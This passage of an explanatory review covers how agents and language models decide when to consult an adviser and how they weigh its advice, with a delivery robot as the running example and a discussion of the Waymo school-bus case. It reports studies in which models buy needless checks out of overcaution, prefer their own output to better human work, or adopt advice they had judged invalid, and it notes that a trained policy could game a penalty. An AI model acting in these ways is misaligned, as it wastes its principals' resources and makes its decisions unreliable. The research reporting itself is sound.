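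The margin in step 4 caused much of the trouble. In theory, the software won't make a losing call if the margin covers every error in its estimates. But the margin needed for that guarantee was 2.14, far more than any answer in these tasks could be worth, so the software never asked when using it. The margin used in practice was roughly a thousandth of that. It covered 97% of the errors overall but only 47% in the cases that matter, where a call was predicted to help. Fitting a separate margin for those cases raised the figure to 85%, still short of the 90% target.

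The software also failed to detect when calls were useless. It made about 60 on GoToLocal, where advice didn't help, and about 90 on another task that the learner could already solve alone. However, raising the stated penalty per call from zero to 0.05 units of reward did reduce calls on GoToObj from about four per episode to none.

The method works much better when its estimates are good. On a simple simulated combination lock, where the researchers could calculate the exact value of each answer, it closed 47% of the gap between never asking and always having perfect advice, with about one call every eight episodes. The rule therefore seems sound, and the failure seems to come from poor estimates of the numbers it uses.

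### A table of 24 situations

Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, got a much more encouraging result in October with a cruder method. Their controller, ARIA, decides when a cheap model working on a long task should consult a stronger one, as in Anthropic's adviser tool, except that the cheap model no longer makes the decision. ARIA makes no attempt to predict the answer. It sorts each decision point into one of 24 states, using three facts that ordinary software can observe:

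- how far the task has got (the first decision point, the next two, any later one, or just before the final answer)
- what the latest output looks like (nothing yet, no error, or an error)
- whether the cheap model has already had advice on this task

That gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. For each state, ARIA keeps two running averages, one for the times it asked and one for the times it didn't. Each average records how the task eventually turned out:

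result = 1 if the task succeeded, otherwise 0, minus a penalty for each call from that point on

On software tasks the penalty was 0.029, so a call had to raise the chance of success by about 3 percentage points to be worth making. Suppose the cheap model is about to submit its work, with no errors and no advice so far. If tasks with a call at that point averaged 0.45 and tasks without one averaged 0.30, ARIA makes the call. During training it chose at random 40% of the time at first and 10% later, to keep collecting evidence for both options. About 150 practice runs were enough to fill the table for each type of task.

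Sowietzki and colleagues tested it with two Gemini models on software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, command-line work from Terminal-Bench, and telephone-company customer service from τ²-bench. One asking policy made a single call at the start of each task, and the others could make up to four calls per task.

| Policy | Software | Command line | Customer service | Cost of software tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
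| Cheap model alone | 18.0% | 21.3% | 72.5% | $11.48 |
| One call, at the start | 24.0% | 24.0% | 70.0% | $10.90 |
| At random | 28.0% | 30.7% | 85.8% | $17.33 |
| When the system's own coordinating model chooses | 29.3% | 30.0% | 87.5% | $15.77 |
| At every opportunity until the calls run out | 34.0% | 35.3% | 87.5% | $21.39 |
| At the start, at the end and when stuck | 41.3% | 34.7% | 83.3% | $21.50 |
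| ARIA | 48.0% | 34.7% | 93.3% | $22.09 |
| Stronger model alone | 62.0% | 51.3% | 98.3% | $45.90 |

ARIA recovered 68% of the gap between the two models on software tasks, 44% on command-line tasks and 81% on customer service tasks, for less than half the cost of using the stronger model throughout. Solving as many software tasks by splitting them between the two models without any advice would have cost $12.86 more.

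The important comparison is with random timing, and the evidence for ARIA is strong on only one of the three benchmarks. On software tasks, ARIA solved 72 of 150 attempts with 2.78 calls per task, while random timing solved 42 with 2.53. On command-line tasks, ARIA solved 52 and random timing 46, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On customer service tasks, ARIA solved 112 of 120 and random timing 103, but random timing made about an eighth fewer calls.

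The coordinating model could call the adviser at any time, but did so only about once every two tasks, and mostly in the last third of the work. Leaving the decision to the models already running the task therefore seems likely to result in asking too little and too late. The fixed schedule did better than the coordinating model's own choices on software and on the command line, where it tied with ARIA, and a builder can set it up in an afternoon.

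The best moment to ask also varied by type of task. On software tasks, more than half of ARIA's calls came just before the final answer. On customer service tasks, 82% came in the later part of the task but before the end. A table trained on one kind of task would probably work poorly on another.

More calls could also make up for worse timing. When the researchers raised the limit to ten calls and asked at every opportunity, success on software rose to about 55%, compared with 48% for ARIA, which made just over half as many calls. In customer service, the same change reduced success.

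### Why one study found good moments and the other didn't

No experiment has isolated the reason, but the two studies differ in several ways that probably matter.

ARIA's adviser could solve 62% of the software tasks by itself, over three times as many as the model it advised, but the BabyAI advisers were so unreliable that following them at every step did harm. When most of an adviser's answers are of little use, there may be few good times to ask.

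The BabyAI learner was also still improving. Good advice helps beginners most, so a policy that makes its calls early gets most of the benefit without having to judge when each call is needed. ARIA's models didn't learn from one task to the next, so the value of a call depended on what was happening in the task. ARIA also beat the policy that used its four calls at the first opportunities, by 14 points on software and 6 in customer service. That policy is the closest in the study to an early schedule, though its number of calls didn't exactly match ARIA's.

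The third difference is the evidence behind each decision. ARIA compared the outcomes of finished tasks, pooled into a few states that recurred often. The gating software had to estimate the value of a single answer at a single step, using a learner whose estimates of the value of its own actions were often wrong. The gating software's success on the combination lock suggests that this was a large part of the problem.

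Sowietzki and colleagues chose ARIA's practice software tasks so that one of the two models could solve each of them, which gave ARIA a clearer signal than a random selection would have. They tested only one pair of models. A well-timed call can still be wasted. In 58% of the software tasks that ARIA failed, the main fault was that the cheap model ignored input such as the advice.

ARIA's approach is the better starting point for the delivery robot, because the robot's trained controller changes little from day to day and the same problems recur, such as blocked doors, crowded lifts and unfamiliar signs. The builder could begin with a plain schedule, in which a robot asks whenever it has been stuck for ten seconds, and record the situation and the outcome each time. Forty robots each asking 40 times a day would produce 1,600 records a day. The builder also needs cases where the robot didn't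 ask, so the robots should skip some questions at random where a wrong choice would do no serious harm. The builder should then compare any policy learned from these records with one that makes the same number of calls at random times, to separate the benefit of good timing from the benefit of having an adviser at all.

### When a mistake can't be undone

An agent that learns from outcomes will make some mistakes. That is acceptable if a mistake costs $2, but some mistakes end the task permanently or hurt someone. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the problem with a choice between two actions. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. It can't learn from a wrong choice in time to correct it, so it has to get the information from someone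 else.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, asked when an agent can do this safely without asking for ever. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what the mentor would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance is the product over all the steps:

overall chance = chance at step 1 × chance at step 2 × … × chance at step *T*

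The agent never sees these chances and learns only from the mentor. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own. The aim is for both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero as the number of steps *T* grows.

Their first result is that this is impossible in general. If all possible situations are divided into many small sections, and a coin toss sets the safe action in each one, the agent learns nothing about the other sections by asking in one. If there are many more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them and is wrong half the time. Each wrong guess adds a tiny risk, but the risks accumulate. In one version of this construction, with 1,000 sections and 10,000 steps, an agent that guesses throughout has about a 29% chance of avoiding catastrophe. With about 32,000 sections and a million steps, its chance is about 2%. The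 mentor's chance is 100% in both cases.

To get round this, Plaut and colleagues make four assumptions. The first, which they call local generalisation, is that advice carries over between similar situations. If *x* is the current situation and *x′* an earlier one, then using the mentor's action from *x′* costs at most a fixed multiple *L* of the distance between them:

|chance with the mentor's action for *x* − chance with the mentor's action for *x′*| ≤ *L* × distance between *x* and *x′*

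The second is that the mentor follows one fixed policy. The third is that this policy belongs to a known family simple enough for an agent to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. The fourth is that the agent can measure how far the current situation is from those it has asked about.

The algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that have matched the mentor's answers. At each step it does the following:

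1. Occasionally, at random, it asks the mentor and uses the answer to update the weights.
2. Otherwise it picks a candidate policy according to the weights and looks at the action that policy proposes.
3. It finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose that same action.
4. If even that one is too different, it asks the mentor. If not, it takes the action.

The weights keep the number of mistakes down, and the similarity test limits the harm from each one. When the agent disagrees with the mentor, it is still taking an action that the mentor approved in a very similar situation. The test applies to the proposed action as well as the situation. If the mentor has never chosen "go through the fire door" in a similar corridor, the robot has to ask, even if the corridor itself is familiar.

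Under these assumptions, both the regret and the share of questions approach zero. The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards in a world they can permanently damage and cannot reset. In that setting, the agent's average reward per step approaches what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point.

This is a real advance in theory, but the rates are very slow. If *n* numbers describe a situation, the 2025 bound on the number of questions grows roughly as

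*T* to the power (2*n* + 1) ÷ (2*n* + 2)

Leaving out constants, an agent whose situation can be described by a single number would ask about 32,000 questions in a million steps, or 3%. With ten numbers, it would ask on 53% of steps, and the share would fall to 10% only after 10²² steps, which at 20 actions a second would take longer than the age of the universe. A delivery robot needs far more than ten numbers to describe a corridor. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and that nobody has solved the problem of recognising unfamiliar situations perfectly, which it requires. They suggest that starting the agent with recorded examples could substantially reduce the number of questions.

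### If the helper makes mistakes

The guarantee compares the agent with its mentor, so the mentor doesn't have to be perfect. But the agent inherits the mentor's errors. If the mentor's choices avoid catastrophe 99.99% of the time at each step, the mentor has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 steps, and an agent that copied it exactly would do no better. Plaut and colleagues argue that a high-stakes system needs a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one, it may be better not to build the system.

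A hosted language model also fits the other assumptions badly. It may give different answers to the same question, so it doesn't follow one fixed policy. A small change in the wording of a prompt can change the recommendation, which is a problem for an agent that relies on similar situations having similar answers.

The value of asking depends partly on the kind of errors the adviser makes. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) simulates a learner watching an expert who is sometimes wrong. When the expert's errors were random, the learner at worst gained nothing from watching. When the errors all pointed to the same false belief about the world, the learner adopted it and did worse than it would have alone. Language models can also err consistently. Shihab and colleagues warn that repeated calls with one prompt tend to reproduce the same error, so asking three times and taking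 the majority answer may add very little.

A learner can correct for an expert's errors if they are consistent. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) bounds the losses of a learner that chooses which experts' answers to buy while still learning how to adjust them. The proof assumes that one fixed rule describes the best adjustment for each expert. If a provider replaces the model, the old adjustment may no longer fit.

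None of this theory gives the delivery robot's builder a usable guarantee, but the original rule still shows how reliable the model's advice must be when an action is irreversible. If a wrong change would cost $500 and a right one saves 50 cents, more than 99.9% of the changes have to be right for asking the model to be worthwhile. To support that figure with 95% confidence, the builder would need to observe about 3,000 changes without an error. It is more practical to list the few actions the robot can't undo, such as going through a door that locks behind it, and have it stop and call a person before any of them, whatever the model recommends.

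## How people and models use advice

A robot that asks at the right moment can still follow a bad answer or ignore a good one. To measure how often this happens, the builder has to know what the robot would have done without the answer.

### Measuring reliance

Suppose the forty delivery robots receive 1,000 answers. Each time, the software records what the robot was about to do before it read the answer, and a person later judges which action was better. In 800 cases the model recommended what the robot had already planned, so it made no difference whether the robot followed it. The other 200 cases form a two-by-two table:

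| | Robot followed the advice | Robot kept its own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was better | 120 | 40 |
| Robot's own plan was better | 30 | 10 |

Reliance is appropriate in the top left and bottom right cells. The other two give the error rates:

over-reliance = bad advice followed ÷ all bad advice = 30 ÷ 40 = 75%

under-reliance = good advice rejected ÷ all good advice = 40 ÷ 160 = 25%

Advice is "bad" here if it is worse than the robot's own plan. If both are equally wrong, following the advice does no extra harm. The Waymo that passed a stopped school bus was acting on a remote assistant's wrong answer. By this definition, it over-relied on the assistant only if it would have waited without that answer.

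The share of cases in which a robot does what the model recommends, which many builders would check first, measures neither over-reliance nor under-reliance. These robots acted as the model recommended in 950 cases out of 1,000, made up of the 800 agreements and 150 changes of plan. Given the same advice, a second fleet could also reach 95% by following 145 pieces of good advice and 5 of bad. Its over-reliance would be 12.5% and its under-reliance about 9%. If a right change saves 50 cents and a wrong one loses $2, as in the earlier example, the first fleet gains nothing overall from its 150 changes and the second gains $62.50. The first fleet followed three quarters of the good advice and three quarters of the bad, so it would have done as well on average by choosing at random which 150 recommended changes to make.

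The table also leaves out every question the robot never sent to the model. To find out how much good advice the robot missed, the builder can have the software send some extra questions and record the answers without acting on them.

Researchers who study people often use simpler measures. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two of them. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer and adopt the adviser's. The weight of advice is for numerical answers:

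weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses that a corridor is 100 metres long, is told 140 and settles on 112 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. Whether that is too little depends on how accurate the two estimates were. If their errors are unrelated, the best weight is 0.5 when both are equally accurate and 0.8 when the adviser's typical error is half the person's.

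### How people weigh advice from other people

Most research on human advice-taking uses the judge-adviser design, in which a "judge" answers a question, sees an adviser's answer, and then gives a final answer. Yaniv and Kleinberger used it in 2000 with questions about the dates of historical events. People moved towards the advice but gave their own first estimate more weight, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. An adviser's reputation also fell more easily than it rose.

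A 2023 meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues also found that people discount advice, putting its average weight at 0.39. The discount varies a good deal, and according to *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), it depends on what people already know, how unsure they are, how expert the adviser seems and how much is at stake. People have to infer expertise from visible cues. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) lists track record, experience and confidence among these cues, and confidence is easy to fake.

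Gino reported in 2008 that, in one set of experiments, people made more use of advice they had paid for than of free advice of the same quality. The proposed explanation was the sunk-cost effect, in which people stick with something because they have already spent money on it. This result needs more caution than the others because Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation found research misconduct in other papers. Gino denies the misconduct.

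### How people treat advice from machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated aid reports, or fails to report, without checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated it in 1999 with students in a simple flight simulator. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had an aid that flagged problems. When the aid failed to flag a problem, students who had it missed the problem 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students who had only the gauges.

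Goddard and colleagues reviewed research on clinical decision-support software in 2012 and estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), which summarises this literature, adds that people skip their own checks most when they have a lot to attend to. It also warns that language models' fluent explanations make them seem more credible.

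Other experiments seem to show the opposite. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, including some mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the person. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported algorithm appreciation. In one of their experiments, people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, saw advice, and then guessed again. On average, they moved 45% of the way toward the advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, and 30% when the same number was labelled as coming from other people.

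The two results conflict less than their names suggest, because Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm fail and Logg's had not. People may well trust a machine at first and then lose trust too quickly once they see its errors. Professional experience didn't help in Logg's experiments, where forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

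Lee and See's 2004 review of trust in automation gives the standard account of how people should trust a machine. Their trust should match what the machine can do, which Lee and See call calibration. It should also change when the machine's ability changes, and it should apply to particular functions and moments rather than to the machine as a whole. By that standard, a supervisor does well to trust the hosted model about paper signs, doubt it about lift waiting times, and doubt it more in the week after an update.

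How much people trust advice can differ from how much they rely on it, so a survey of opinions won't show how people act. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people discussed a donation with either a language model or another person. They preferred the model's advice, but the amounts they gave did not differ between the two groups, or from the amounts given by people who had no advice. Only 64% of the people talking to a human believed it was one, which makes the comparison slightly less clear.

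Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that, on average, people working with an AI system did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The combination tended to do better than the person alone when the person was the stronger party, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, so people who were worse at the task were also bad at recognising when to defer. A delivery robot that consults a much more capable model is likewise the weaker party deciding when to defer.

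### When the advice-taker is a model

In software agents, the system that reads the advice is often a language model too. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the judge-adviser experiment on several language models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. The model chose between two latitudes for a city, was told whether another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100% had chosen the same one, and then answered again. The experimenters invented the adviser, so they could set its answers and accuracy.

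They also varied whether Gemma could see its own first answer, which is impossible with people because they remember their answers. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 85% of the time if the first answer was hidden and 39% of the time if it was visible, even though the visible answer contained no new evidence. An agent may therefore be less likely to change its decisions in response to advice if its harness keeps earlier decisions in the prompt than if the harness trims them.

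Kumaran and colleagues compared each change in confidence with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose the model is 80% confident in option B and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks A. The revised confidence in B should be

(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

so the model should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma's reaction to disagreement was on average 2.6 times as large as it should have been. A drop 2.6 times too large would take the 80% down to about 37%, and the model would switch. Supporting advice moved it by roughly the right amount. Even an adviser described as 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, usually got its way unless Gemma's initial confidence was above 77%, though some of those switches would have happened without any advice.

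People mostly give advice too little weight, but here Gemma gave opposing advice too much. GPT-4o behaved much like Gemma, while a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model ignored the adviser. These were the models of early 2025, so the numbers will have changed, but a builder still can't assume that a model errs in the same direction as a person or another model.

A much larger study came out in September 2026. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, ran more than ten million trials on twelve models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. A typical item asks for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and tells the model that a calculator gave 137. They describe the result with a formula that comes to this:

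final odds of the suggested answer = (initial odds) to the power *w* × pull of the advice

The odds compare the suggested answer with the correct one, and *w* is the weight on the model's prior odds. Under Bayes' rule, *w* = 1. Suppose the model initially assigns the correct answer nine times the probability of the suggestion, and the advice has a pull of 20. With *w* = 1, the final odds are 20 ÷ 9, or about 2.2 to 1 for the suggestion. With *w* = 0.3, they are 20 ÷ 9^0.3, or about 10 to 1.

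In nine models tested on arithmetic, *w* was between 0.30 and 0.85 when the suggestion came from a user and between 0.00 and 0.44 when it appeared as the output of a tool. The models discounted their own beliefs in both cases, but more heavily for a tool. All nine also accepted a user's suggestion more often when it was worded "My calculator showed" rather than "I believe the answer is", typically by about 18 percentage points, although nobody had checked that a calculator was involved. A harness that passes the adviser's answer along as a tool result therefore gives it more influence over the model, even if the builder didn't intend this.

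A model is also most easily misled by the mistakes it already tends to make. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time, but comparable wrong answers only 6% of the time. This is a problem for anyone who pairs a cheap model with a stronger one from the same family, since the two may well share some mistakes.

The same wrong suggestion could help one model and hurt another. On problems that a model could almost never solve alone, a wrong answer close to the truth raised its success rate from 0.4% to 15.6%. On problems it normally solved 76% of the time, a similar suggestion cut the rate to 22%, and on problems it had always solved, the rate fell to 41%. Kawada and Kellis conclude that no rule based only on the source's reliability was best for any of the nine models, because how much a model should defer depends on how good it is at the question.

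Their most worrying result is that models follow advice they can recognize as wrong. They asked models whether a proposed solution to a logic puzzle was valid. Separately, they offered the same solution as a suggestion while the model was solving the puzzle. Models adopted between 93% and 100% of the invalid solutions they had rejected when asked to check. Similarly, people's opinions of the advice in the donation study failed to predict what they did. A builder who finds that a model can judge advice correctly has therefore learned little about whether it will act on that judgment.

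### Good advice that goes unused

Under-reliance can be the larger problem once a system has a strong adviser, though over-reliance gets most of the attention. Ignored input was the main fault in 58% of ARIA's failed software tasks. Sowietzki and colleagues had people check a sample of these cases, and the checkers confirmed that the cheap model had received relevant advice and had not acted on it.

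Ignored advice accounted for a larger share of failures in systems that got more or better-timed advice. The share was 16% when advice came at random moments, 47% with a fixed schedule, and 71% when the cheap model got advice at every opportunity, up to ten times. Part of the rise occurred because advice removed other kinds of failure. But the number of failures from ignored advice also rose, from about 17 with random timing to about 48 with frequent advice.

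On software tasks, the cheap model ignored advice most often just before it submitted its work, in 36% to 40% of cases. ARIA also called the adviser most at that point. In customer service, where most of the advice came earlier, the figure stayed below 7%. Perhaps a model is less likely to change an answer it has already finished, as Gemma was when it could see its first choice, but the study didn't test this.

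Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found something similar when it tested models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a set of tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, which the group grades by the standard it applies to people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, which were among the strongest available, met that standard, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. A model with that preference is a poor judge of whether a suggestion improves on its draft, though preferring its own finished work isn't quite the same as rejecting advice.

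### Models that weigh an adviser's record

An advice-taker can do better if it keeps a record of who has been right. Feng, Huang and Poria (2026), in *BaRe-Mem*, tested this with a model that could read answers from six advisers. They replaced a growing share of those answers with fluent, relevant and wrong ones. On a mix of harder question sets, Qwen3-14B scored 66.5% alone and as follows with advice:

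| Misleading answers | Always uses the advice | Keeps a record | Questions on which the record favours advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69.8% | 76.1% | 90% |
| 25% | 65.6% | 72.8% | 83% |
| 50% | 60.4% | 71.6% | 76% |
| 75% | 55.2% | 69.9% | 61% |
| 100% | 50.6% | 68.6% | 21% |

Without the record, the advice was already doing slight harm when a quarter of it was misleading. The record estimates how likely each adviser is to be right on this kind of question, and how likely the model is to be right alone. The model uses the advice if

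trust × (accuracy with good advice − accuracy alone) ≥ (1 − trust) × accuracy lost to bad advice

where trust is the estimated chance that the most reliable adviser is right. Suppose good advice would make the delivery robot right 90% of the time and bad advice costs it 20 percentage points. If it is right 70% of the time alone, it should use the advice when trust is at least 50%. If it is right 85% of the time alone, trust has to reach 80%. So a builder who improves the local controller should also raise the bar for following the model.

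The method has three practical limits. It requires feedback on which answers were correct. It also requires access to the model's internals, which a hosted model doesn't allow. Finally, it makes its choice after the advisers have answered, so it doesn't reduce the number of calls.

Newer models can sometimes work out for themselves when to rely on a partner. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 simulated tasks with an unreliable partner. The models had to decide when to rely on the partner, check its work or help it. The tasks stated all the rules and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice exactly. GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly 99% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, did so 81% of the time.

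The most common mistake was being too cautious and buying tests of the partner that weren't worth the cost. In 32 tasks the best choice was not to buy a test, but Claude Sonnet 5 bought one in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. One test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models bought it. More than half of the needless tests could not have changed any later decision. Haiku also skipped 8 of the 42 tests that were worth buying.

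Some models also passed up chances to learn from ordinary work. In one task, a model could reserve the routes recommended by two advisers or rely on one adviser alone. Reserving both was slightly cheaper at first, but it revealed only that at least one route had worked. Relying on one adviser revealed whether that adviser was right, which made later decisions cheaper and lowered the total expected cost from 9.28 to 8.68. In 15 tasks of this kind, Sol took the informative option every time, Sonnet once and Haiku never.

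Telling a model how reliable its partner is helped very little. When given the exact probabilities in a subset of the tasks, Haiku corrected six of its eight mistakes but made five new ones, and GPT-6 Luna corrected four of six but made three new ones. Real advisers come without stated rules or known error rates, so Sol's 99% is best read as what a strong model can do when someone has already worked these out.

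### What carries over to a robot's rules

Pride, fatigue and the desire to get one's money's worth don't affect a programmed rule. If the delivery robot's rule is to follow the model whenever the recommended lift is working, the robot treats free and paid answers alike. Such a rule can still produce some of the same errors people make, for non-psychological reasons.

Algorithm aversion is the clearest case. Suppose the robot stops consulting the model after three wrong answers in a row. A model that is right 80% of the time will produce such a run once every 155 calls on average, or about every four days at 40 calls a day. The robot then permanently stops using a good model, because it collects no more evidence about it. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) explains that a system sees outcomes only for advice it uses or checks, so it can't detect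 improvement in a model it has stopped using. The paper recommends continuing to test a random sample. The same lack of evidence can cause over-reliance, since a system that stops checking a model with a good record won't detect it getting worse.

A rule can also react too strongly to recent results. Samani and Atkeson recommend giving old outcomes less weight where the model may change without notice, which helps the rule keep up. But a robot that judges the model on its last ten answers will see six or fewer correct about 12% of the time even if the true rate is still 80%. A longer record varies less by chance but takes longer to show a real decline.

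A robot's builder can introduce automation bias through a design choice. If the builder removes the robot's own check for closed doors because the model usually reports them, the robot will miss a closed door whenever the model fails to report it, much as the students with the aid missed what the gauges showed. Software can also skip a check when it runs out of time, which has the same effect as mental overload in a person.

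People use advice more when they have paid for it because of human psychology, so a model would do the same only if its builder trained it to. Hu and colleagues penalize their asking policy when it asks and the plan stays the same. This is sensible as long as the policy controls only whether to ask. If the same network also decided whether to accept the new plan, it could avoid the penalty by accepting changes it didn't need.

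Confident advisers also have more influence on any program that takes their stated confidence at face value. In an early example, *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Dagenais and David (2024) gave advice to a learner in FrozenLake, a grid with holes in the ice. Each piece of advice had three parts that added up to 1: belief that a square is good, disbelief, and uncertainty. The software combined the advice with the learner's starting policy. If all four moves started at 25%, a half-certain warning about the square to the right lowered the chance of moving there to 16%.

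Over 10,000 attempts, the learner reached the goal about 600 times without advice, 1,450 times with advice at an uncertainty of 0.8, and 9,400 times with fully certain advice about every square. But the adviser knew where the holes and the goal were, so the experiment tested only the effect of its stated certainty and not the effect of wrong advice. Under the same formula, a fully certain warning cuts the chance of a move to zero, even if the warning is mistaken and the move leads to the goal. A builder who feeds a language model's stated confidence into a rule like this should first check how often the model is right at each level of confidence.

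A trained policy is harder to predict than a fixed rule because its response to advice depends on its training. If the adviser was nearly always right during training, the policy has had little training in when to reject advice. If the adviser was poor, the policy may ignore a better one later. The builder can test for both problems in a simulator by planting wrong answers among good ones, wording the wrong answers both cautiously and confidently, and filling in the two-by-two table for each wording. If a language model receives the advice, the builder should also vary whether the planted answers arrive as a tool result or a user's message.

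The findings on how people use advice apply directly to the people around the robot. If an employee has to approve the model's recommendation before the robot goes through a locking door, the employee may approve it without checking on a busy afternoon, or distrust the model for weeks after one bad answer. The builder should record that employee's decisions in a separate table.

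## Checking advice before acting on it

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. The bus was picking up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a staff member in Michigan answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, which is illegal in Texas. It didn't hit anyone. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board.

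Over the next few weeks, Waymo and six other companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo wrote that its software "can refuse any guidance it deems unsafe". Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Markey's office cited the Austin case as a reason to doubt these assurances.

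The preliminary report establishes the order of events and that they happened in clear weather and daylight. It doesn't explain why the assistant answered "No", what pictures the assistant had, or how long the exchange took. It also doesn't give the software's confidence in its reading of the signals, or state whether the car would have stayed where it was without an answer. Until investigators find out whether it would have, nobody can tell whether the advice caused the violation or only failed to prevent it. The senator's staff asked whether the assistant held a US driver's licence, because Waymo requires only a local licence of its staff in the Philippines. This assistant was in Michigan, so a foreign licence is an unlikely explanation.

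Waymo's software had already mishandled school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes a Waymo car that slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus in September 2025 and then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. Waymo updated the software in about 3,000 cars and said it had finished by mid-November 2025, two months before the Austin case. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*.

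The NTSB has since added a 25 March incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. It had not published a final report by early December. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### How an average hides the hard cases

A builder might respond to the Austin case by looking for a more accurate adviser, but an adviser with a high average can still be poor at the questions it actually gets. Suppose the delivery robots face 1,000 decisions, of which 900 are ordinary and 100 are unusual. The hosted model is right 95% of the time in ordinary situations and 65% in unusual ones. The local controller is right 90% and 70% of the time. These are the numbers of right decisions under four policies:

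| Policy | Ordinary (of 900) | Unusual (of 100) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the model | 855 | 65 | 92.0% |
| Never ask | 810 | 70 | 88.0% |
| Ask only in unusual situations | 810 | 65 | 87.5% |
| Ask only in ordinary situations | 855 | 70 | 92.5% |

The model is more accurate on average than the robot's own software, by 92% to 88%. But a robot that asks the model only when something looks unusual does slightly worse than one that never asks, and the calls add to its running cost. This can easily happen when a robot asks because it is unsure, since the scenes that confuse its own software may also confuse the model. The builder therefore has to measure the model's accuracy on the questions the robot sends, which is 65% in this example.

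Asking the model in unusual situations may still be worthwhile if the robot can reject some of the bad answers. If the model and the controller err independently, following the model improves about 20 of the 100 unusual decisions and makes about 25 worse. A check that stopped half of the harmful changes and none of the good ones would raise the number of good decisions from 65 to about 77, compared with 70 for the controller alone.

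The cheapest checks should run first:

| Check | An answer it would reject |
|---|---|
| Valid format | "It depends on how urgent the parcel is" |
| Freshness | "Pass the trolley on the left", after someone has moved the trolley |
| Permitted actions | "Push the fire door open" |
| Safety veto | "Keep going", with a person 2 metres ahead |
| Execution test | "Take lift C", when the robot has a better option |
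| Reliability record | "The lift will be here in a minute", from a model that is usually wrong about waiting times |

### Format, freshness and permitted actions

The format check tests only whether the software can read the answer as one of the available options. The safest method is to give the model a numbered list and accept only a number from it. Software that searches free text for the name of an option can choose one the model advised against, since "do not take lift B" contains "take lift B". When the robot can't read an answer, it should treat it as missing and not guess, as Shihab and colleagues' learner does.

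Next the robot applies the expiry times and rechecks the facts it recorded with the question. In Austin, an expiry time alone wouldn't have helped. The stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so the right answer hadn't changed since the car asked. The assistant may have been looking at an old picture, a possibility the senator's staff asked about, but "No" was already wrong when it arrived.

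The list of permitted actions limits what any adviser can make the robot do, however persuasive the answer is. Driverless-car companies set different limits. May Mobility's staff can suggest or approve only "driving choices proposed by the vehicle", and Aurora's staff have no access to steering, brakes or accelerator. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, though it had never used the tool outside training. Tesla allows the most, since its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

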